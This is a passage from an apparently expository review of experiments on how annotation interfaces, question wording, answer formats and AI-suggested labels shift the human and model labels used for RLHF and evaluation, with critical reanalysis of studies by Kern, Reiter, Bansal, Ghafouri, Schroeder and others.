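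That conclusion goes further than the original paper, which did not find any arrangement clearly better. There are no known correct labels for these tweets, so a higher rate of hate speech labels could mean that annotators missed less hate speech or that they applied the label too often. Higher balanced accuracy means only that a model predicted other annotators' labels better. Also, four-fifths of the pooled test labels came from arrangements with separate screens.

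### An earlier experiment that seems to disagree

The same research group had already run a similar experiment. *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) tested how the structure of a hate speech task affects the labels. The table below gives the figures Kern and colleagues quote from that paper, plus a column for their sum.

| Arrangement | Hate speech | Offensive language | Sum |
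|---|---|---|---|
| Single screen | 41.3% | 40.0% | 81.3% |
| Hate speech first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 82.0% |
| Offensive language first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 73.1% |

In this experiment, the single screen produced the most offensive-language labels, but in the later one it produced the fewest. Question order also seems to matter far more here, with a gap of 7.3 points in hate speech labels instead of 1.4.

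The two experiments counted different things. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), a set of slides on the earlier experiment, shows that 1,007 Prolific annotators labelled 20 tweets, and that those who saw the single screen could choose only one category. When the hate speech question came first, annotators saw the offensive language question only if they answered "no". When the offensive language question came first, they saw the hate speech question only if they answered "yes".

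In that last version, everyone who marked a tweet as hate speech had already called it offensive, yet the hate speech figure (39.3 per cent) is higher than the offensive-language figure (33.8 per cent). The 33.8 per cent must therefore exclude tweets that annotators also marked as hate speech. So "offensive language" in the 2022 results means offensive but not hateful, and the two figures add up to the share of tweets that received either label.

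Much of the disagreement comes from how the two studies counted offensive language. In the 2022 study, when the hate speech question came first, the hate speech share was 5.3 points higher than on the single screen and the offensive share was 4.6 points lower, so annotators had mostly moved tweets from one category to the other. Kern and colleagues let annotators give a tweet both labels, so their offensive-language figures include hateful tweets. We can't convert the 2022 single-screen figure to the later definition, because those annotators weren't asked whether the tweets they called hate speech were also offensive. The results therefore don't contradict each other about whether a single screen raises or lowers offensive-language labels.

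Some of the 2022 annotators also had a "don't know" button. According to *Position*, fewer than 3 per cent of them used it, and the button did not change the overall distribution of labels.

### Clicks, fatigue and contrast

Survey respondents can learn that answering "yes" brings follow-up questions and begin to say "no", which researchers call motivated misreporting. Both two-question versions of the 2022 experiment offered a similar shortcut. Annotators skipped the second question by answering "yes" to hate speech in one version and "no" to offensive language in the other. The labels shifted toward the answers that saved a screen. Hate speech labels were most common in the version where "yes" was the shortcut, and the share of tweets with any label was lowest in the version where "no" was.

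Kern and colleagues removed the shortcut by always asking both questions on separate screens, and the effect of order on hate speech labels nearly vanished. This suggests that the follow-up rule, more than the order itself, caused the earlier gap. But the tweets had also changed and annotators could now give both labels, so these differences may also have contributed.

The follow-up rule could also have lowered the hate speech count even if no annotator was trying to save effort. The tweets came from a collection whose original annotation task treated hate speech and offensive language as mutually exclusive. An annotator who understood the labels that way might answer "no" to offensive language because they considered the tweet worse than offensive, and so never reach the hate speech question.

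Effort could also explain the low rates on Kern and colleagues' single screen. Annotators could move on after one tick, and a second took extra work, whereas "yes" and "no" took equal effort on separate screens. Hate speech was also listed first. If annotators stopped at the first box that fitted, the rate for offensive language should have dropped more than the rate for hate speech, and it did, by about 7 points compared with the alternating screens, against 1 to 3 points for hate speech.

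But people may have ticked one box because they thought only one was right. Seeing two categories together can make their differences seem more important, an effect psychologists call distinction bias. The tutorial may have added to this. It defined offensive language as language that does not meet the requirements of hate speech, but then gave an example of a tweet containing both. Kern and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations with their data, and wish they had included a sixth arrangement with the options reversed.

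Alternatively, the single screen may have been fine and the yes-or-no questions may have drawn too many "yes" answers. The public dataset could help test this. The share of tweets with neither label should be about the same in both layouts if people on the single screen merely left out second ticks, but lower on the alternating screens if the yes-or-no questions encouraged people to say "yes".

In the two-pass arrangements, annotators applied each label less often when it came second. The share labelled offensive language fell from 59.0 to 54.4 per cent, and the share labelled hate speech from 33.5 to 31.8 per cent. Kern and colleagues suggest that annotators were tired or bored by the second pass, but they did not test this. Beck's doctoral thesis, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), reports a later study in which annotators became slightly less likely to mark tweets as hateful or offensive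 as they went on, though the cause can't be identified from that study's design.

Fatigue can't explain the whole pattern, though. Annotators with the single screen saw at most 50 screens instead of 100, so they should have been the least tired, yet they marked the fewest tweets. And even in the second pass, annotators marked hate speech more often than those with alternating screens, who saw just as many screens. Perhaps people find more hate speech when they go through a batch looking for nothing else.

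**Contrast.** Judging whether a tweet is offensive could make the same tweet seem more or less hateful, in which case swapping the questions should change the answers. But when the questions were on alternating screens, swapping them changed the offensive-language share by only 0.3 points and the hate speech share by 1.4.

The preceding tweets seem to matter much more than the preceding question. In the 2022 experiment, annotators marked a group of middling tweets as hate speech 51 per cent of the time after seeing less hateful tweets and 33 per cent of the time after seeing more hateful ones. That 18-point gap is larger than any difference between layouts in either experiment, but it is based on very few tweets, and Beck calls it "initial evidence".

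Showing tweets in random order stops one sequence from affecting everyone in the same way, but each judgement still depends on what came before it. Random order also conflicts with active learning, in which people next label the items a model would learn most from. If the model picks several extreme tweets in a row, they could change how annotators judge the next one.

### Language models as annotators

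Replacing people with language models does not remove the sensitivity to design, even though models don't get bored or try to save clicks. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, using 12 versions of the task. The versions differed in whether a model gave both labels in one reply, with either label first, or answered two separate prompts; whether it saw one tweet at a time or six together; and whether it had to state its confidence. The researchers ran every version three times, collecting 755,999 judgements on each of the two questions.

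Labels from repeated runs of the same version with the same model had a median kappa of 0.91 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). When the version changed, the median fell to 0.76. The share of tweets marked as hate speech ranged from 14.5 to 53.0 per cent, depending on the model and the version. GPT-5.4 was among the most stable models, but its majority label still changed between versions for about one tweet in seven.

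An estimate of the share of offensive tweets from a sample of 3,000 usually has a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points either way. Reiter and colleagues calculate that the margin grows to 11.1 points when they include repeated runs and changes in task design, and to 12.8 when they also include the choice of model. Collecting more labels with a single version of the task would not reveal this added uncertainty.

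They also conclude that models are more sensitive to design than people. For models, the standard deviation in the share of tweets labelled was 4.6 points for offensive language and 5.1 for hate speech across the six versions that did not ask for confidence. For people, it was 3.3 and 2.7 across the five arrangements. The experiment shows that models are sensitive to design, but it can't settle whether they are more sensitive than people, because the two groups did not face the same changes. No human arrangement put six tweets on one screen, and batching had one of the larger effects on the models, lowering offensive-language labels by 5.9 points on average.

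In the paper's most surprising comparison, asking for both labels together lowered people's offensive-language labels by 6.0 points but raised the models' by an average of 2.7 points when offensive language came first. The drop among people may come from boxes they left unticked, an option the models lacked because they had to give an explicit answer for each label. Results also varied widely between models. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B rose by more than 6 points, while GPT-5.4, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B hardly changed.

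Reiter and colleagues say a model's stated confidence can't replace a test of several designs, partly because asking for confidence itself raised offensive-language labels by 2.3 points. Their figures suggest that it is still useful for finding doubtful cases. About 93 per cent of the time, GPT-5.4 reported lower confidence for a tweet whose label changed between versions of the task than for one whose label stayed the same. A developer could send low-confidence tweets to people for review, but couldn't tell from the scores which version was right.

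Reiter and colleagues did not train a model on these labels, so we don't know how much of the variation would carry over to a model trained on them. They also kept the wording of the definitions and basic instructions fixed, and changing it might well have added to the variation.

### From labelling tweets to comparing answers

Kern and colleagues assigned people to the arrangements at random and found no meaningful demographic imbalance between the groups, so we can conclude that the arrangements caused the differences in the labels. We can't attribute those differences to a single feature, because moving from one screen to two also changed the way people answered. The result applies directly only to American Prolific workers judging English tweets.

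The 7-point fall in offensive-language labels is not enough to determine how many preference labels would change. An annotator judging a tweet compares it with a standard, such as a definition of hate speech, and a layout can change how strictly people apply it. Choosing between two chatbot answers instead involves comparing them with each other. If a layout makes both answers seem less harmful by the same amount, the shift cancels out, because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between their scores.

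A layout would change preferences if it affected one response more than the other, or if it made annotators give harm less weight relative to helpfulness. The experiments on tweets measured neither effect. They also could not detect a tendency to favour the first response, because annotators judged each tweet separately.

The results apply more directly to the yes-or-no questions that OpenAI's contractors answered about problems in each InstructGPT output. Combining those questions into one tick-all-that-apply list could plausibly lead annotators to report fewer problems. Answering the questions might also affect the ranking that follows. Researchers could test this by giving the same sets of outputs to two randomly assigned groups, one ranking them before answering the questions and the other afterwards.

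## Experiments on question wording, answer scales and the stability of preferences

An annotator can judge two chatbot answers by scoring each one or by choosing the better of the two. If people had a settled opinion of each answer, both methods should rank the answers the same way. In two experiments, the methods often gave different results, usually because one produced a tie and the other a winner.

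### Scoring answers and choosing between them

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) checked whether the answer that scored higher when rated on its own was also the one people chose in a direct comparison. They used 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Thirteen workers on Mechanical Turk scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and another thirteen saw them in pairs and chose the better one or "equal". They combined three people's judgements in each format before comparing the results.

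| Higher score | People chose A | People chose B | People chose "equal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 13.1% | 7.8% | 8.2% |
| Answer B | 6.4% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| Neither (same score) | 12.4% | 15.1% | 13.3% |

Scoring answers and choosing between them gave different results for 59.4 per cent of pairs. Only 14.2 per cent of all pairs were reversals, where people chose the lower-scoring answer. In another 45 per cent, one format gave a tie and the other a winner.

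We can't attribute all of this to the format, because different people used each one, and people disagree even when they use the same format. The researchers measured that disagreement by comparing a fourth worker's choices with the majority of three others, giving full credit for a match and half credit when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7 per cent. Scored the same way, agreement between the majority choices in the two formats was 63.1 per cent. Two majorities should agree more often than one person and a majority, so the format may still have had some effect. But ordinary disagreement between people could account for much of the 59 per cent.

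A third format kept the 1-to-7 scale but showed both answers together. These scores ranked the answers differently from the separate scores for 58 per cent of 500 pairs. Bansal and colleagues think people attend to different qualities when they see two answers side by side. However, they don't say how many of the disagreements involved ties, or how often a second round of separate scoring would have disagreed with the first.

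The paper also has little evidence about which qualities people attend to. According to the abstract, people gave denser answers higher scores but favoured accuracy when choosing between answers. In the example the paper discusses, however, the people choosing preferred the denser answer and the people scoring marked it down.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, recruited 33 graduate students in computer science to judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's early preference dataset in two formats, with two students per pair. Each student scored each answer from 1 to 5 and, at a different time and in a different order, chose between the two answers or answered "none".

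A student's scores and choices agreed 60 per cent of the time and gave opposite results 12 per cent of the time. Two students who both used the choice format agreed 59 per cent of the time and gave opposite results 19 per cent of the time. Switching formats therefore changed the answers no more than switching students did. Some of the 12 per cent must be ordinary changes of mind, but no one judged the same pair twice in the same format, so the share is unknown.

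Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things, partly because agreement between formats was weaker than agreement between students. It was weaker only after they removed the pairs on which students strongly disagreed, which automatically raises agreement between students. On the full data, agreement between formats was slightly higher than agreement between students.

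In this experiment, choices were about as reliable as scores. Agreement between students, adjusted for chance, was 0.40 for choices and 0.38 for preferences inferred from scores. Choices may still be quicker or easier to give.

The separate scores also provide a check for position bias. Students chose answer A 43 per cent of the time and answer B 37 per cent. But when they scored each answer on its own, 23 per cent of the A answers got the top score, against 16 per cent of the B answers, so the better answers probably happened to come first more often.

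### How the format affects which model looks better

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the format changes the outcome of a model evaluation. They trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, using GPT-3.5 labels for both because human labels were too expensive. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions. Human evaluators compared the picks with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

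When the evaluators chose between answers, a random Alpaca answer won 33.9 per cent of the time. Answers picked by the reward model trained on scores won 39.2 per cent, and those picked by the model trained on choices won 45.1 per cent. When the evaluators scored the answers instead, the model trained on scores improved on a random Alpaca answer by 5 points and the model trained on choices by 4.3 points. Training on choices therefore looked about twice as helpful as training on scores when evaluators chose between answers, but the two looked almost equally helpful when evaluators gave scores.

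The researchers describe this as each evaluation format favouring the model trained on the same kind of feedback. The results support only half of that claim, because with 553 instructions, the 0.7-point advantage of training on scores could easily be due to chance. Ties don't easily explain the pattern. They count as half a win for each side, so a format with more ties should shrink both improvements, but only one shrank much.

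### Ties and "don't know"

Most of the disagreement between formats involves ties, so it matters whether annotators can record a tie. The students answered "none" 20 per cent of the time, and the combined verdict of the Mechanical Turk workers was "equal" for 31 per cent of pairs. Neither experiment withheld the option from a random group, so we can't tell what those annotators would have chosen without it.

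A judge that has to pick a winner may choose based on the order of the answers. Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of answers under instructions that didn't allow a tie. They asked about each pair twice, with the order reversed, and recorded "equal" if the model changed its choice, which it did on 47 per cent of pairs. If they had asked only once, the dataset would have recorded those order-dependent choices as preferences.

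Answer order may influence people less than it did GPT-3.5, but forcing them to choose could still affect the results. Suppose annotators consider 20 per cent of pairs equal and, without a tie button, pick the first answer in 60 per cent of them. Then 12 per cent of all labels are near-arbitrary votes for the first answer and 8 per cent for the second. A model whose answers always come first would gain a lead of 4 percentage points.

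Even when an interface lets annotators mark a tie, training may not use the ties. Bansal and colleagues dropped every "equal" label before training on choices, because the usual loss function requires one answer to be preferred. This leaves the model with no direct evidence that the two answers in a tied pair are about equally good. A developer could instead count a tie as half a vote for each answer, which would pull the two answers' fitted scores closer together.

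An annotator who chooses "don't know" has not reached a verdict, unlike one who chooses "equal". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites opinion surveys in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers. In the 2022 hate speech experiment, however, few annotators used the "don't know" button. This may be because they had the tweet in front of them, whereas a survey can ask about a policy that people have never considered.

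### Judging outcomes and judging decisions

The wording of a question can change people's answers even when their values stay the same. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught participants the scoring rules of a simple driving game, then asked for their preferences between pairs of short clips, each showing part of a vehicle's route across a grid.

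In the researchers' main example, the vehicle loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for collecting a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. There are at least two reasonable ways to compare clips. One uses partial return, the total points earned during each clip, and the other uses regret, the number of points the driver's decisions lost compared with the best possible route.

Suppose the goal is six moves away, so the best possible total is 50 − 6 = 44. Both clips last three moves. In one, the vehicle collects a coin but ends seven moves from the goal. In the other, it drives straight towards the goal and ends three moves away.

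| | Detour for a coin | Straight towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Best total still possible | −2 + 43 = 41 | −3 + 47 = 44 |
| Regret | 44 − 41 = 3 | 44 − 44 = 0 |

Even when two people assign the same values to coins, moves and the goal, one who judges by partial return prefers the detour and one who judges by regret prefers the straight route.

An algorithm that learns from these preferences must assume one method or the other. It replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula with the partial return, or with the regret with its sign reversed, and finds the point values that best explain people's choices. If it assumes partial return but people judge by regret, their preference for the straight route will lead it to wrongly give the coin a negative value, because the clips have the same number of moves and differ only in the coin.

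The researchers tried three ways of getting people to judge by the method the algorithm assumes. In the first, they displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it, without telling participants to use the number. A real interface couldn't do this, because the point values are what the developer is trying to learn. In the second, they taught participants to calculate one of the two quantities and let them practise. In the third, they changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", and the others were asked either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

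The table shows whether people's choices moved towards the intended method, compared with a randomly assigned control group.

| What changed | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers displayed beside the clips | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
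| Question wording only | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

In the test with a different game, participants learned the method with the vehicle and then judged clips of a spaceship, with new point values. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired participants, and those trained in regret did report more trouble focusing. Regret training also had less room to shift judgments, because people with no training already tended to judge by regret.

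A further experiment added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it had earned. The group's choices did not move significantly towards that method, but they did move significantly towards regret, which the researchers had not intended. A designer who rewords a question therefore needs to check how the new wording affects people's answers.

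The evidence for training and wording comes from groups of nine or ten people. Each person made dozens of judgements, and the statistical tests treated each one as a separate observation, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. The groups trained in the first game also saw different questions, so that experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training. The displayed numbers were tested on larger groups and had a clearer effect, but they are the only change a developer couldn't use in practice.

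The researchers also tested whether the new labels helped an algorithm learn the right point values. Displaying the numbers generally helped, as did training people in regret. Training them in partial return made the results worse, even though their choices then fitted the algorithm's assumption better. The researchers attribute this to limits on what an algorithm can recover from partial-return labels.

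All of these tasks involved trajectories (sequences of moves) rather than chatbot answers. When an annotator compares single answers to one prompt, there are no later moves to consider, so the difference between the two methods largely disappears. The difference could matter when people judge a long conversation or an AI agent's work. A reviewer might approve a coding agent's risky change because it happened to work, or reject it because the decision was poor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their approach to be useful for such longer tasks, but did not test it on language models.

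### When someone swaps the recorded choice

In Wu's experiment, the interface gave people false information about what they had chosen. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some choices, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four trials per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

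Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps (9 per cent), and 39 of the 50 reported none. One participant had chosen an answer that used the planet Venus to explain why people call Lucifer the morning star. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

Some people who did not report a swap still remembered their original choice. Language models sorted the written reasons by which answer they referred to. In 34.5 per cent of swap trials, the reason matched the answer the person had originally chosen, and in 21 per cent it matched the substituted one. In another 35.5 per cent, the reason was too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". Nine people who had reported no swaps during the task described them in a questionnaire at the end. Some participants may have noticed something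 odd but assumed it was a fault in the website, or not thought it worth mentioning.

The result is evidence that people remembered their choice poorly or were only weakly committed to it. It doesn't show that the first label was wrong, because the swap came after the choice. A person can have a good reason for preferring an answer and forget it a few seconds later, especially after reading many similar pairs. To find out whether the preference itself was unstable, Wu would have had to ask people to choose between the same pair again.

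The experiment also doesn't measure how often labels are wrong in practice. Ordinary annotation tools don't deliberately replace people's choices, and many keep both answers on the screen. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time, but those labels came from other people, so the figure measures agreement between people rather than whether each person would answer the same way twice.

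The experiment casts doubt on whether a confirmation page would catch a programmer's accidental click on the wrong answer, since Wu's participants saw something very similar and few objected. Asking for a written reason is no better as a check, because some people readily defended an answer they had rejected. Showing both answers again, with the recorded choice marked, might work better, but Wu did not test this.

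A false confirmation could also affect later labels. Wu cites an earlier experiment with pictures of faces, in which people's later choices tended to follow the choice an experimenter had falsely attributed to them. If the same happens with chatbot answers, an error on one screen could spread to the next. Wu's reward-model simulations leave out this possibility.

### Repeated and reworded items

Ghafouri and colleagues looked more directly for unstable judgements, using two existing datasets in which the same person had rated similar items more than once. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar items and called a person's ratings of a pair inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

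By this measure, 19.9 per cent of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7 per cent of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because in a later check with the same similarity threshold, 54.9 per cent of nearly 44,000 pairs were inconsistent. The larger set probably includes different answers to the same prompt, which people may have good reason to score differently.

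Some inconsistencies are difficult to explain as changes in a real opinion. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers call such ratings "non-attitudes", meaning answers from people who have no opinion but have to enter something. They applied this label to 25 of 44 cases in which someone had given very different scores to an identical exchange. They selected these cases because the scores differed, so we can't infer from them how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

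PluriHarms also includes requests that the researchers judged to mean the same thing despite different wording. Across three such pairs, 16.7 per cent of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings. The group averages help separate random variation from a shared effect of the wording.

| Pair of requests | Differed by more than 30 points | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|
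| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 and 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

For the app, many individuals rated the two versions very differently, but the changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. For the reactor, the average rating fell by 15 points, and adding more annotators would not correct that shift.

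People may have had a reason to rate the reactor requests differently. One was for a rapid increase in reactivity while "ignoring alarms", and the other was for maximising power while suppressing automatic shutdowns. Both are dangerous, but an annotator could reasonably find the first more alarming. The difference in wording was also in the requests people rated, not in the question they answered. The comparison shows that harm ratings can be sensitive to wording, but it doesn't directly measure an interface effect.

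### Does filtering remove noise or minority views?

A developer might want to remove ratings from unreliable annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms changes the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of requests and shifts the average rating by more than 13 points.

The researchers divided annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half, and the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average. If both halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points.

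The 18.6 per cent figure should also be treated with caution. To obtain majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each request. Compared with draws from all annotators, the verdict changed for 17 requests when they drew only from the consistent half and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. They don't give the total number of requests alongside these counts, so it isn't clear how the percentage follows from them. Removing a random half of the annotators would probably change some close verdicts too, but they don't report that comparison.

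The larger problem is how they measured consistency for this test. They grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, rather than using repeated items. They then divided this by the variation expected from the same number of requests drawn at random from all of that person's ratings. A ratio near 0 means that a person rates everything in a theme alike, and a ratio near 1 means that the theme does little to predict how the person will rate a request.

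An annotator with stable preferences can still get a high ratio. Suppose two annotators each rate five requests about violence and five about privacy. The first rates every violence request 90 and every privacy request 10. The second rates the worst request in each theme 90 and the rest 10. Each would repeat their own ratings a week later, but the first has a ratio of 0 and the second a ratio of about 1.1. The second is also more permissive, with an average rating of 26 against 50. A filter based on this ratio would remove the second annotator for making distinctions within a theme.

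The published results don show how many of the people in the less consistent half were like this. But the ratio correlated strongly and negatively with average harm ratings (−0.65), so the filter would disproportionately remove people who rate requests as less harmful. The researchers take this as evidence that unreliable ratings make the results more permissive. The correlation would look much the same if permissive people judged each request more individually.

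Age, sex, ethnicity, income, education and political views barely predicted who would have a high ratio, so the filter probably wouldn't exclude any one demographic group. It could still exclude a minority opinion held by people from many groups, such as the view that a chatbot should answer most questions about dangerous subjects.

Filtering may therefore still remove real minority views. A better test would be to have people rate the same requests again later. If permissive annotators changed their answers more often than strict ones, their ratings would be less reliable and deserve less weight. If they gave the same answers both times, their ratings would reflect real disagreement with the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that no one yet knows whether filtering with their measure improves a reward model.

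### When an interface effect counts as a bias

Calling a difference between labels a bias implies that some labels are better than others. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that what makes a label good depends on the annotator's role, which developers rarely state. Annotators may be extending the developers' judgement, providing evidence, or exercising authority over how the model should behave.

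In the first role, annotators try to answer as the developers would if they had time to label everything themselves. A suitable question is "Which best fits company policy?" An interface effect is a bias if it moves labels away from the developers' view, and developers can check for such bias by labelling a sample themselves. Training annotators to judge clips by regret would be legitimate in this role, just like explaining any other company rule.

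Labels can be evidence of either a fact or a community's opinions. When annotators judge whether an answer is true, a bias is anything that moves labels away from the truth, and experts' judgements deserve more weight. Labels for what people find offensive should reflect the range of opinion, so an interface that makes everyone agree could be badly biased, because real disagreement is part of what the developer wants to measure.

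In authority, the least familiar of the three roles, a representative group of people has a say in what the model may do, somewhat as a jury or legislature does. Coyne's example of a suitable question is "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" The group's decision counts because of who made it, so there is no separate correct answer to compare it with. If two fair wordings lead to different decisions, we may be unable to say which is biased. We can still object to an unfair procedure, such as requiring one click to approve an answer but five to reject it.

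This role probably doesn't fit most of the experiments described so far. Coyne argues that a lone annotator has no such authority, and that a group can have it only if its members are a random or representative sample and the developers agree to be guided by them. Workers who happen to accept a task on Mechanical Turk or Prolific usually meet neither condition.

Choosing an answer because it came first is a bias in all three roles, because screen order isn't part of company policy, isn't evidence that an answer is true or inoffensive, and gives a representative group no reason to prefer that answer. When scores and choices disagree, it is harder to tell which format is biased. For factual questions, researchers could compare both with known answers. For questions about community standards, they would need to know which format better captures the range of opinion, and neither Bansal and colleagues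 nor Dsouza and Kovatchev measured that.

The roles also help with the filtering problem. If annotators are supposed to apply a company's strict rules on harm, the company could reasonably drop the permissive ones. Dropping them would distort the result if the aim is to learn what the public considers harmful, and would take away their vote if the annotators have authority. High agreement between annotators is a useful check when they are applying a company's rules or identifying facts, but Coyne points out that there is no reason to expect it when they represent a divided public.

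Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing the annotators' role for each. For instance, experts could check whether an answer is accurate, while a representative sample judges whether it is offensive. The argument is philosophical, and Coyne did not test such a design. Splitting one question into several also changes the interface, which could shift the labels, as separate screens did in Kern and colleagues' study.

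## Experiments on suggested and pre-filled labels

Many annotation tools show annotators a model's label first, and the annotators decide whether to keep it. Developers like this approach because it promises to save time and money while a person still approves every label, but its value depends on whether annotators catch the model's mistakes.

### How often people follow a suggestion

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 people recruited through Prolific. The main task used 200 quotes from discussions of COVID-19 and vaccination among New York residents. Annotators ticked the themes they found in each quote, choosing from 20 labels under seven questions. One question asked what had influenced the speaker's health decisions, with options such as "Family & Friends" and "Employers". Five people labelled each quote, and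 the researchers normally kept a label if at least three ticked it.

Each annotator saw one of four versions. The control version had no suggestions. The second showed "Suggested tags:" and GPT-4's labels below the quote, and the third also stated that the tags came from AI. The fourth highlighted GPT-4's labels in colour among the answer options. The paper also calls these highlighted labels "pre-filled", but doesn't say whether their boxes were already ticked. This matters because an annotator who does nothing accepts a ticked box but leaves out a label that is only highlighted.

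The table shows what share of GPT-4's labels the annotators also applied.

| People who had to apply the label | No suggestions | With suggestions (range across the three displays) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Telling annotators that the labels came from AI made little difference. Highlighting produced the 38 per cent at full consensus. Schroeder and colleagues take this as a sign that the display affects how strongly people follow suggestions, but their significance test compared highlighting with no suggestions, not with suggestions in text. The lowest of the three displays still reached 28 per cent, so most of the rise came from showing a suggestion at all.

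The suggestions could have misled people or reminded them of labels they had overlooked. In one of the paper's screenshots, a speaker praises a local organisation for its children's activities and for helping people get jobs. GPT-4 suggests "Employers", although the speaker doesn't mention a health decision. An annotator in a hurry might accept that label because the quote mentions jobs. But someone searching through 20 labels will miss some that fit, and a good suggestion would correct the omission. Both effects would increase the annotators' overlap with GPT-4, and the experiment can't separate them because the task has no agreed right answers.

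The suggestions did not make the work faster. Annotators averaged 54 seconds per quote without suggestions, 78 or 79 with suggestions in text, and 66 with highlighting. But everyone who saw suggestions also had to rate their helpfulness after each quote, so we can't tell how much of the extra time that question took. The text and highlighting groups both answered the question, so they can be compared more fairly with each other, and highlighting was about 12 seconds faster.

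People who saw suggestions also said they understood the task better and felt more confident in their answers, but they failed the comprehension checks about as often as people who saw none. Each person answered only two check questions, chosen because nearly everyone had agreed on the answers in a trial, so the checks would have detected only a serious loss of understanding.

### Majority voting can strengthen a default

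As with a layout that favours the left-hand response, adding voters can strengthen the effect of a default. If each annotator independently applies a label with probability p, the chance that at least three of five do so is:

P(majority) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Suppose five annotators work independently, and each has a 30 per cent chance of applying a certain label. A majority will apply it 16 per cent of the time. Now suppose a model suggests the label, and each annotator has a 50 per cent chance of accepting the suggestion without judging it and otherwise judges as before. Each annotator's chance of applying the label rises to 65 per cent (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), and the chance that a majority applies it rises to 76 per cent.

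| Number of people voting | Label applied without the default | Label applied with the default |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 65% |
| 5 | 16% | 76% |
| 25 | 2% | 94% |

The default raises individual use of the label by 35 percentage points and majority use by 60. Majority use rises more because voting pushes rates below 50 per cent towards zero and rates above 50 per cent towards 100, and this default raises individual use from below 50 per cent to above it. If only a fifth of annotators accepted the default, individual use would be 44 per cent and a majority of five would apply the label 39 per cent of the time. Adding enough voters would then remove the default's effect on the majority label, whereas in the original example it makes that effect nearly total.

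A change in majority labels is therefore a poor guide to how much individuals changed. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, the three thresholds limit how many of the five people can have applied each label on average, so individuals must have applied between 30 and 54 per cent of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and between 65 and 78 per cent with them. The individual rise could have been anywhere from 11 to 48 points.

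### Inflated scores for the model

If people's labels move towards a model's, the model will look better when a developer tests it on those labels. Schroeder and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which is 1 if the model finds every correct label and adds no wrong ones, and 0 if it finds none. GPT-4's F1 averaged 0.47 when unassisted majority labels were treated as correct, and 0.79 when the labels came from people who had seen its suggestions in text. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both tests. When Llama 3.1 70B supplied the suggestions, its F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

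The change could also affect what a researcher concludes about the speakers. Without suggestions, a majority of annotators found only 4 quotes in which someone based a health decision on data. With GPT-4's suggestions, the number was 19, and this motivation went from the rarest of three personal motivations to tied for second. The exact counts are doubtful, though, because an appendix lists only 12 quotes to which GPT-4 gave this label, and comparing 12 model labels with 19 human labels can't produce the F1 of 0.81 that the paper reports.

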